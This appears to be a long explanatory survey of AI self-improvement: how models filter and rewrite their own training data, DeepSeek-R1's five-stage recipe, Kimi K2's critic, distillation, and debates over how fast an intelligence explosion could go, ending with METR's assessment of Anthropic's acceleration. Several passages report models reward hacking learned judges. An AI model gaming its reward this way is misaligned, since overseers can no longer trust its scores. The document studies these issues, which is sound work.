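Unlike filtering, rewriting can also add errors. Alibaba's researchers report in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) that when they had a model turn pages into Wikipedia-style articles, it sometimes invented references and web addresses. When they had a model write questions and answers about a page, they let it decline if the page was too poor. Moonshot compares each reworded passage with its source before training on it.

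*Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites a larger comparison, in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Training on the top tier of Nvidia's own collection gave an average of 60.1% on ten tasks, compared with 57.0% for DCLM, another filtered web collection, and 53.2% for FineWeb-Edu. The collections differ in their filters, sources and use of rewriting, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

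### DeepSeek-R1 from start to finish

In post-training the model writes the answers itself, so the self-improvement loop appears in full. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model, and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo followed the same recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets it out in five stages:

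1. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to predict text, trained by RLVR, with 16 answers to each question and a second reward for using the required format. After 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek named this model R1-Zero.
2. R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. The developers sampled its answers to thousands of problems, kept those that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3, an assistant built on the same base model, tidy them up. Human annotators set the style and checked the results. The base model then trained on these examples.
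3. The new model went through RLVR as well, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
4. It then wrote several answers to each of a large set of prompts, and the developers kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out, the fine-tuning on this data started again from the original base model, as in STaR.
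5. A last round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. It used answer keys and tests for reasoning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Language models acted as judges in two of these stages. In the fourth stage, simple rules couldn't compare some answers with the reference answers, so DeepSeek-V3 was given both and judged whether the model's answer was correct. This is much easier than judging an answer without a reference.

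The helpfulness reward model used in the fifth stage was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The developers averaged the judgments, dropped pairs rated too close, and made sure that the preferred answers were not longer overall than the rejected ones.

DeepSeek also used a model to write verifiers. For 7,655 programming problems without public tests, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs to generate tests. The developers measured the quality of these tests using solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. They used the correct solutions to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that caught mistakes in the incorrect ones.

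The table shows how the model's scores, in percent, changed from stage to stage. On ArenaHard, a language model compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Model after each stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 2. Fine-tuning on tidied answers | 59.0 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 77.0 |
| 3. Reinforcement learning with answer keys | 74.0 | 95.9 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
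| 4. Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| 5. Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 | 92.3 |

Nearly all the mathematical ability came from the first stage, which used no model as a judge. The fourth stage, where DeepSeek-V3 helped filter the data, raised the AIME score by 4 points and slightly lowered the MATH-500 score. A larger gain on a code-editing test, from 25.6% to 44.8%, probably came from new software-engineering examples. Both the data and the training method differ from row to row, and DeepSeek did not report a run with the same answers and without V3's judgments, so we can't tell from the table what the filter contributed.

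The jump on ArenaHard in the last stage calls for some caution because DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the reward model's training data using ArenaHard's judging prompt. Answers were therefore judged by similar criteria in training and on the benchmark. People may well prefer the new answers too, but this score can't establish that.

DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 steps because more training against them could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, training against answer keys and tests had lasted 10,400 steps in the first stage alone. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it had no reliable way to check them.

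### Kimi K2's critic

DeepSeek dealt with an unreliable judge by stopping early, whereas Moonshot tried to keep the judge reliable. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on essays, advice and other tasks without a correct answer, the same model acted as a critic and compared pairs of its own answers using written rubrics. Some rubrics describe what Moonshot wants from an assistant, some target known forms of reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. The critic had already learned to judge from preference data.

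During reinforcement learning, the critic kept training on tasks with known answers. For example, an automatic check determines which of the model's attempts at a mathematics problem are right, and the critic learns from the result. Moonshot argues that this ties the critic's subjective judgments to objective ones and lets it keep up as the generator changes. Moonshot calls the process "closed-loop", but the labels come from answer keys and tests, so it is not a closed loop in the usual sense of self-training.

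The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues support part of this argument. Together they suggest that a judge should keep training as long as its labels are good.

It is uncertain whether better judgment in mathematics leads to better judgment of essays. If longer solutions to hard problems are more often right, the critic could learn to prefer length and apply that preference to essays, where it would be a bias. Training on known answers would then make the critic worse at the tasks the training was meant to help with. Moonshot credits the method with broad improvements in writing and reasoning, but its account of the critic includes no comparison with a frozen one. People could settle the question by rating essays from two models that differ only in whether the critic kept learning.

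Moonshot also used a model as judge more simply, to filter examples of tool use. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. Other models played the users and simulated the tools' responses. A judge compared each attempt at a task with a rubric for that task, and Moonshot kept only the successful attempts as training data. For programming tasks, Moonshot also ran real code and tests, since a simulated tool can behave differently from a real one.

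DeepSeek has since taken a similar approach with DeepSeek-V4, dropping separate reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The model being trained judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with only a small set of human annotations. Like Moonshot, it reports no comparison with the method it replaced.

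The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tested only V3's judging. V3 scored 87.0% on RewardBench, which asks a judge to compare a fixed set of answers, and 89.6% when it voted six times. These scores were about the same as those of the best OpenAI and Anthropic models at the time. DeepSeek used this result as a reason to have V3 give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions. But a judge can do well on fixed answers and still fail once a model is trained to get high scores from it.

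### Distillation or self-improvement

If a stronger model writes or judges the training data, the student may only be catching up with that model. This is distillation, and it can't take the student far beyond its teacher unless something else also contributes. The claim about the gap concerns a different case, in which a model learns from its own filtered output.

R1-Zero is the clearest case of self-improvement among these models, because it wrote its own answers and fixed rules scored them. Its base model may still have learned from other models' output. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include synthetic text in the base model's training data, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also says that the large amount of mathematics and code in that data enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which gave reinforcement learning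 something to select from. At a success rate of 15.6%, 93% of groups of 16 answers include at least one right answer.

The later stages of R1's training are harder to classify. DeepSeek-V3 tidied some answers and judged others, but it shares a base model with R1 and is weaker at reasoning than the model it was judging. Its judgments relied on reference answers, which could make up for its weaker reasoning.

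DeepSeek's V3 report measures a plain case of distillation. Training the older V2.5 model on data from a DeepSeek-R1 model raised accuracy from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench. It also made answers to the mathematics problems about twice as long. Alibaba likewise used a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to teach Qwen3-Coder-Next. Nvidia had Qwen3-30B-A3B rewrite pages for Nemotron 3 Nano. Those two models are about the same size, but the teacher was still an outside source of skills.

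With FineWeb-Edu, the student trains on text written by people, and Llama's judgments affect only which pages are included. If about 9% of pages pass, each decision carries less than half a bit of information on average. But Llama was far more capable than the small models that Penedo and colleagues trained, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can select its own training data equally well.

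Developers now also distill models into versions of themselves. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists for V4, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then combined them by "on-policy distillation". The combined model $q$ writes an answer, the specialists $f_i$ give their own probabilities for each next token, and training reduces

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f_i),$$

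where $w_i$ is the weight of each specialist. Moonshot did something similar for Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, with nine specialists that it had trained in-house.

This is distillation, because the last step mainly transfers abilities that the specialists already have. The term can mislead, though, because whether the process counts as self-improvement depends on how the specialists got those abilities. If a specialist learned mathematics from its own attempts and an answer key, the company's models have improved without a stronger teacher.

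As a rough rule, distillation could explain the whole gain unless the final model outperforms every model that wrote or judged its data. If it outperforms them all, something else must have contributed, but that could be a better design or more human text rather than the filter.

### Which comparisons isolate the judge

Few of these reports change one thing at a time. The table lists the comparisons that come closest:

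| Source | Difference between the runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | Web pages with or without filtering | A model's grades, as learned by a classifier |
| *From Data to Device* | Original or rewritten pages | Rewriting by another model |
| *Kimi K2* | Repeated or reworded text | Rewording, but not the critic |
| *BeyondWeb* | Good or poor sources for rewriting | Choice of source |
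| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | With or without data from R1 | Distillation |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | With or without synthetic questions | The added data as a whole |

The last of these, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), shows why the choice of comparison matters. Nvidia had models write questions and answers based on the training portions of public benchmarks, then filtered the results. Adding this data during 100 billion tokens of further pretraining raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%. Average scores for programming and common sense rose by less than 2 points, and mathematics scores barely changed. The data clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether the filtering contributed, or whether the model mostly got used to a style of question.

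Only Penedo and colleagues directly test a model's judgment as a filter, and they test it on web pages, with small models. A similar test in post-training would be simple to design. A developer could sample one large set of answers and train two copies of a model on equal numbers of them, one on answers the judge chose and the other on answers chosen at random. A third copy, trained on answers chosen with true labels, would show how much a better judge could add.

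Developers also have little reason to publish filters that failed. The DeepSeek-R1 report is a partial exception because it records failed attempts, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses it as a case study for that reason. DeepSeek tried models that judge each step of an answer but gave them up because it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and because training against such a judge led to reward hacking. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from developers who release their models' weights, so practice at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may differ.

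## Arguments about verification and the speed of recursive self-improvement

In the methods described so far, a model learns from its own filtered answers. Developers can also have models write code, design experiments and propose new training methods, so that each model helps to build the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design a still better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. The new machine could then do the same. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

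Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later described a "seed AI" that redesigns its own cognitive algorithms, including the ones it uses for the redesign. In a passage quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he adds that the benefits begin only once the system already has some general intelligence.

AI that improves AI does not necessarily lead to explosive growth in capability. Suppose capability doubles in a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential, and if each takes longer than the last, growth is slower than exponential. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider the first pattern possible in principle. They note that frictions usually flatten such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches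 infinity, and that nobody knows when those frictions would set in for AI research.

### When judging is the slow part

Verification may be one source of friction in recursive self-improvement. AI can make ideas and code easy to produce, but a lab still has to find out which ideas work. That takes experiments, which need compute and time, and research taste, the ability to guess in advance which experiments are worth running.

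Suppose that producing ideas and code takes 80% of research time and judging them takes 20%. If AI makes production $s$ times faster and judging $v$ times faster, research as a whole speeds up by

$$S=\frac{1}{0.8/s+0.2/v}.$$

If production becomes 20 times faster and judging stays the same, research speeds up about 4.2 times. Judging then takes 83% of the time, so doubling the speed of production raises the overall speedup only to about 4.5, and no increase in production speed can raise it above 5. If production is 20 times faster and judging is three times faster, the overall speedup is about 9.4.

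This assumes that the ideas are as good as before. If AI's ideas succeed only half as often, the lab has to produce and judge twice as many for each success, and the speed-up falls from 4.2 to 2.1. If they succeed twice as often, the speed-up rises to 8.3, even though the experiments run no faster.

Taste can therefore provide much of the benefit of faster experiments, even if it isn't very good. If 5% of ideas work, and a model choosing which to test accepts 60% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad, then out of 1,000 ideas, 30 good and 190 bad ones pass. The lab needs about 7 experiments per success, instead of 20 without the model. The model also rejects 20 good ideas, but this matters little if new ideas are easy to generate.

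### Stronger checks and larger gains

Chen and colleagues argue that verification limits every kind of self-improvement. Their July 2026 survey ranks proof checkers as the strongest signal, followed by feedback from running something (tests, compilers and benchmarks), then learned judges, and last the model's own confidence or agreement among its answers. Across the survey's 1,250 papers, they find that systems using stronger signals have shown stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

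The pattern would probably appear to some extent even if verification made no difference to improvement, because researchers can only demonstrate a gain where they can measure one. Chen and colleagues also suggest that researchers favor tasks that are easy to verify, since experiments in mathematics and programming are quick to run and publish. Both effects would concentrate reported successes in the top levels.

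The survey describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence. Models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information, and the amount of change per round fell by 55%. When a single verification step was added in the third round, the changes became larger again. But the experiment measured only how much the text changed, so it doesn't show whether the revisions improved it.

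Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a research direction from choosing one. Judging can be tested, and in one benchmark built from 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models rated the proposals as sounder than human reviewers did. Choosing comes before judging and requires deciding which questions to consider and noticing when an old one no longer matters. A lab with flawless tests could spend years improving a score that no longer measures anything useful, and a better verifier at any of the four levels would not reveal the mistake.

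*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Everyone knows what success would look like for a new drug, but trials take years. The value of a new concept, such as entropy, may become clear only after other people have built theories and measurements on it, so no existing test can score it fairly at the start. Faster experiments would speed up the evaluation of the drug, but not necessarily that of the concept.

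Progress could still be fast even if people have to keep choosing the research questions. If choosing them takes 5% of research time and AI makes everything else almost instant, research could go up to 20 times faster. This calculation doesn't account for people choosing the wrong questions, which may be a bigger problem than the time spent choosing.

### The case for a slow or bounded loop

Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development without setting off a runaway loop of self-improvement. Lambert argues that such a loop would require models to keep improving models, each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and no new friction to build up. Lambert thinks friction will break these assumptions and that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, and calls this "lossy self-improvement".

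Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement will be slow mainly because the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already run experiments to lower a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. But lowering the loss doesn't always make a model more useful to people, and getting better at some tasks doesn't necessarily make it better at designing its successor. Good researchers have to make many changes work together. In post-training, Lambert says, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things.

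Lambert also cites the "complexity brake", an argument by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Part of the evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are a poor measure of scientific progress, though, and weak evidence of how fast AI could do research.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, quantifies the same doubt, estimating that even fully automated AI research would need a feedback loop roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than today's data suggest just to sustain itself. Naam's argument is based on diminishing returns, since ideas get harder to find and keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated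 AI.

One way to make "stronger" precise comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder, and $\chi$ is the share of the potential benefit that remains after the development process. If $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 0.2, a gain of 10 units leads to another 2, then 0.4, and the total never exceeds 12.5. If it is 1.2, the same gain leads to another 12, then 14.4, and the gains keep growing. Naam's estimate would put $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$ between about 0.1 and 0.2, assuming the two measures are comparable.

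Verification affects $\chi$, because AI-written research that fails evaluation never reaches the next AI model. If $a/\sigma$ is 1.5 and half the potential benefit survives, $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 0.75 and improvements fade. If 80% survives, $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is 1.2 and improvements amplify. Better verification could therefore change whether improvements fade or amplify, as well as the speed of progress. In the simplest version of the model, by contrast, more compute or staff speeds up progress without changing $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$.

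Even above the threshold, delay also limits the growth rate of the extra capability to at most $\ln(\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}})/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time an improvement takes to produce a better research model. With $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}=1.5$ and a six-month cycle, the extra capability doubles about every ten months at best. If research gets harder quickly enough, $\mathcal R_{\mathrm{AI}}$ later drops below 1 and the explosion ends by itself.

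Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that most evaluations of recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that in their first open-ended test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote. If they are right, extrapolating from easily checked tasks would overstate how close AI is to automating research.

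The bottleneck they emphasize most is outside the lab. A superhuman system might propose a cure quickly, but hospitals, regulators and clinical trials would still take time. This could be true even if AI research sped up enormously, so the argument is more about the effects of an intelligence explosion than its speed.

### The case for a fast loop

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast for the AI Futures Project that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organization METR of how much AI has accelerated work at Anthropic. They convert this estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup in progress.

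These forecasts assume that research taste improves with the models, as other abilities do. Extending the recent trend in taste gives a date of July or September 2027, even without further acceleration from automation. Extending developers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. A fuller model that includes automation gives a median of February 2027. In its median case, AI's taste matches that of a typical researcher by September 2026.

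Several of these dates depend on the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even the most aggressive earlier version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026, and Lifland and colleagues don't yet know why it was wrong. The model's current forecasts could therefore be too fast or too slow.

A speed-up of 1.7 also does not test the verification argument, because it is far below the limit of 5. In the earlier formula, making production about twice as fast is enough to reach 1.7, even if judging does not improve.

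Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines an objection to the idea that better algorithms alone could cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The objection is that researchers need chips for experiments, so even a large number of AI researchers would end up waiting for results.

Davidson states the objection with a standard formula from economics:

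$$Y=\left[\alpha K^\rho+(1-\alpha)L^\rho\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

$Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is research labor and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The crucial number is $\rho$, which describes how easily labor can replace compute. If $\rho$ is negative and compute stays fixed, unlimited labor can only raise the pace to $\alpha^{1/\rho}$ times today's. With $\alpha=0.5$, the ceilings are:

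| $\rho$ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 102 |
| 0 | None |

The earlier arithmetic about judging uses the same formula, with $\rho=-1$ and a weight of 0.2 on the slow input. It assumes that extra thinking can't replace any judging. If $\rho$ were −0.2 instead, making production 20 times faster would speed up research 9.4 times, not 4.2, and the maximum speedup would rise from 5 times to 3,125 times. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far thinking can replace testing.

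Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but Davidson thinks −0.2 to 0 is more likely for AI research. Researchers with a lot of time to think can design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn from smaller runs. More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. The economic estimates mostly compare larger and smaller numbers of workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter.

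A skeptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer of those experiments, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is a good argument against treating the number of such experiments as a hard limit on progress, though more of them might have made it faster.

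Data from AI companies haven't settled the value of $\rho$. Chen and colleagues describe a study of four leading labs from 2014 to 2024 in which labor could substitute for compute under one model, but not under another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

### Can small experiments predict large ones?

Some methods help mainly in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new architecture makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. A lab that tested it only in small runs might drop it. Repeating the small runs wouldn't reveal the larger gain, because repetition only reduces noise.

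This also affects estimates of how fast software could improve without more chips. Suppose a company's new model used $3\times10^{25}$ computing operations, and last year's algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it. The new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At last year's scale of $10^{25}$, they might have looked only 2.5 times as efficient, because last year's algorithms might have needed only $2.5\times10^{25}$ operations to match them.

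Davidson guesses that companies measure progress over short enough periods to keep this bias small. But in many models, an explosion requires a ratio $r$, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, to be above 1, so even a small bias can matter when $r$ is close to 1. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by about a quarter, which would turn an $r$ of 1.2 into 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, so they don't show whether $r$ is above 1 for AI research.

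Davidson's view on this has changed. In September 2026, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* called such methods a plausible way for an explosion to fail. By late November, Davidson thought they were probably not a significant drag, but asked companies to publish the measurements that would show whether they were.

### Can judgment be trained?

The September essay also argues that AI can learn to do research it currently does badly. A company can watch its AI researchers fail, then have models write tests, grading rubrics and practice environments for the missing skill. Davidson expects this to work above human level because setting a hard problem and verifying the answer are easier than solving it.

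The argument is less convincing for research taste. Davidson acknowledges that there is plenty of data on coding and much less on good research taste. Checking a program with good tests is clearly easier than writing it, but judging whether a research direction will matter in two years may take about as much insight as coming up with it. A lab could train a model to predict which experiments will succeed, since it eventually sees the results, but those results would arrive slowly for the large, long-running projects where good predictions would save the most time.

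Davidson expects the loss of human examples to cause a one-time slowdown but not to stop progress from accelerating. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still half as long as the one before.

That conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same size. If judging became twice as hard at every step and took up nearly all the time, the three steps would take 12 months each and the acceleration would disappear. There is some reason to worry, because a fixed verifier can become less effective as the generator improves. But a lab would also be improving its verifiers, so the outcome depends on whether they improve faster than judging gets harder.

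### Where the two sides differ

Both sides accept that research needs testing, and that a low loss or a high benchmark score is easy to check once a model has been trained. Supporters of a fast loop can argue that a lab may need little beyond these scores for a long time, because lowering the loss has historically produced more capable models. Lambert agrees that AI will be good at this kind of optimization. The two sides disagree about whether selecting for these scores will keep producing better AI researchers, or whether the scores will become a worse measure of research ability as agents optimize them harder.

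They also disagree about whether AI's judgment will improve along with its other skills. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate AI's research taste as they would any other skill. Lambert expects AI's research ability to saturate because the search is too wide and the goal too vague, and Chen and colleagues doubt that verification extends to choosing research questions at all. If taste does keep pace, the bottleneck eases as models improve; otherwise, easily generated ideas mostly add to the backlog of experiments.

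Some of the apparent disagreement is about what counts as fast. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress will happen in less than one, but only about a 20% chance that more than ten years will. Someone who expects a brief burst and then a plateau could accept the 60% estimate and still call the process bounded.

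The forecasts also differ less than the rhetoric does. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. They were asked, in effect, how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%, and both considered the difference modest.

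Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the self-improvement loop into three links: better AI provides more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The METR estimate suggests that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought. This counts against the most pessimistic view, that extra labor barely helps without faster growth in compute, but doesn't test the view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes, "It could still go either way." Naam's essay predates the estimate, so its claim that there were no signs of acceleration needs revisiting, but its argument about diminishing returns may still hold.

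### From one model to a research organization

Most of the limits on self-training apply to closed loops, which take in no outside information, but a research organization can run experiments. Each experiment brings in information that no model in the organization had, so the data-processing inequality doesn't prevent the organization from learning something new. An experiment can also disprove a belief that every copy of a model shares.

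Experiments also give wrong results, but repeating them often helps. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 ideas work, and that an experiment detects 80% of those but also passes 5% of the rest by mistake. About 58 ideas pass, of which 8 work. If those 58 are tested again, and the errors are independent of those in the first round, about 9 pass, of which 6 work. The share of ideas that work rises from 1% to 14% after the first round and to 72% after the second, which adds only 6% to the number of experiments. Repeating self-verification rarely helps this much, because a model that misses an error once tends to miss it again.

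Some results about single models also apply to research organizations. Experiments can only select among ideas that someone has proposed, so coverage still matters. Reward hacking is as much a danger for an organization as for a model. Small training runs that undervalue methods suited to large runs are a consistently biased verifier, and AI researchers that work 20 times faster would only encounter that bias sooner.

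The survey's distinction between judging results and choosing questions also applies to research labs. A lab with perfect experiments could still waste its compute if it chose its questions badly, much as the Lean proposer without targets or a guide generated useless theorems despite a sound checker.

A lab could test whether its models' judgment is improving along with their coding speed by recording how many experiments it needs for each improvement that survives in the final full-size model. It would have to account for improvements becoming harder to find, for example by giving old and new models the same set of past research problems with unpublished results. If newer models need fewer experiments on those problems, their judgment is improving. If they only write the code faster, the calculation that treats the effort of judging as fixed is the better guide.

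## Observations of AI systems doing AI research

AI companies already use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. Measurements of a whole company can show that its research has sped up, but it is hard to tell from them why. Tests that give AI agents a single research problem make it easier to see where the agents fail, but so far these tests cover only a handful of problems.

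### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Several recent forecasts rely on one estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

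The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

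METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also cover its analysis of bottlenecks. METR reports seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the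 next year, but the public can't tell whether it considered how much work it takes to judge ideas. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### Faster researchers or more experiments

If nothing else changes, doubling a company's overall progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. In a simple model where research labor $L$ and compute for experiments $C$ matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to $\sqrt{LC}$. If $C$ stays on its old trend, $L$ has to rise by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

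Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found the results weak evidence of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate their own speedup. Counting code can mislead if the average line becomes less useful. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, provided that each line is as useful as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

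The required speedup is also much smaller if the company runs more experiments. Tripling both $L$ and $C$ triples the rate of algorithmic progress, whereas labor alone would have to increase ninefold to do the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company would increase both, because more productive researchers have more ideas to test. In Tadepalli's version of the model, progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Of METR's 80%, 44 percentage points would then come from AI's direct contribution and 36 from extra experiments.

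This calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more compute for experiments at the same price per unit. Whether AI should also get credit for experiments that it made worth running is partly a matter of definition. But how the credit is split matters a great deal for the question of verification, because labs use experiments to find out which ideas work. If Tadepalli is right, AI made ideas and code cheaper, and Anthropic kept up by paying for more testing. Verification would then be a real constraint, but Anthropic could relieve it by spending more, as long as it could find more chips.

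Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, quotes an Anthropic researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." If the quotation is accurate, it fits this account, because coming up with ideas and testing them now slow that researcher down more than writing code does.

A rival explanation attributes little of the faster progress to AI systems doing research. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when agents were too weak to do much research. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Both changes could be the one-time effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. In that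 case, checkable answers would still have mattered, but because they provided training rewards, not because they helped models do better research.

The assessment also can't compare research that is easy to check with research that is hard to check, because it measures progress on tasks with clear answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's public capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. So a doubling of progress on such an index may correspond to a smaller change in open-ended work.

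### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Loss is about as easy to check as any result in AI research. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each next token in a text it hadn't seen, so calculating it doesn't require a judge.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

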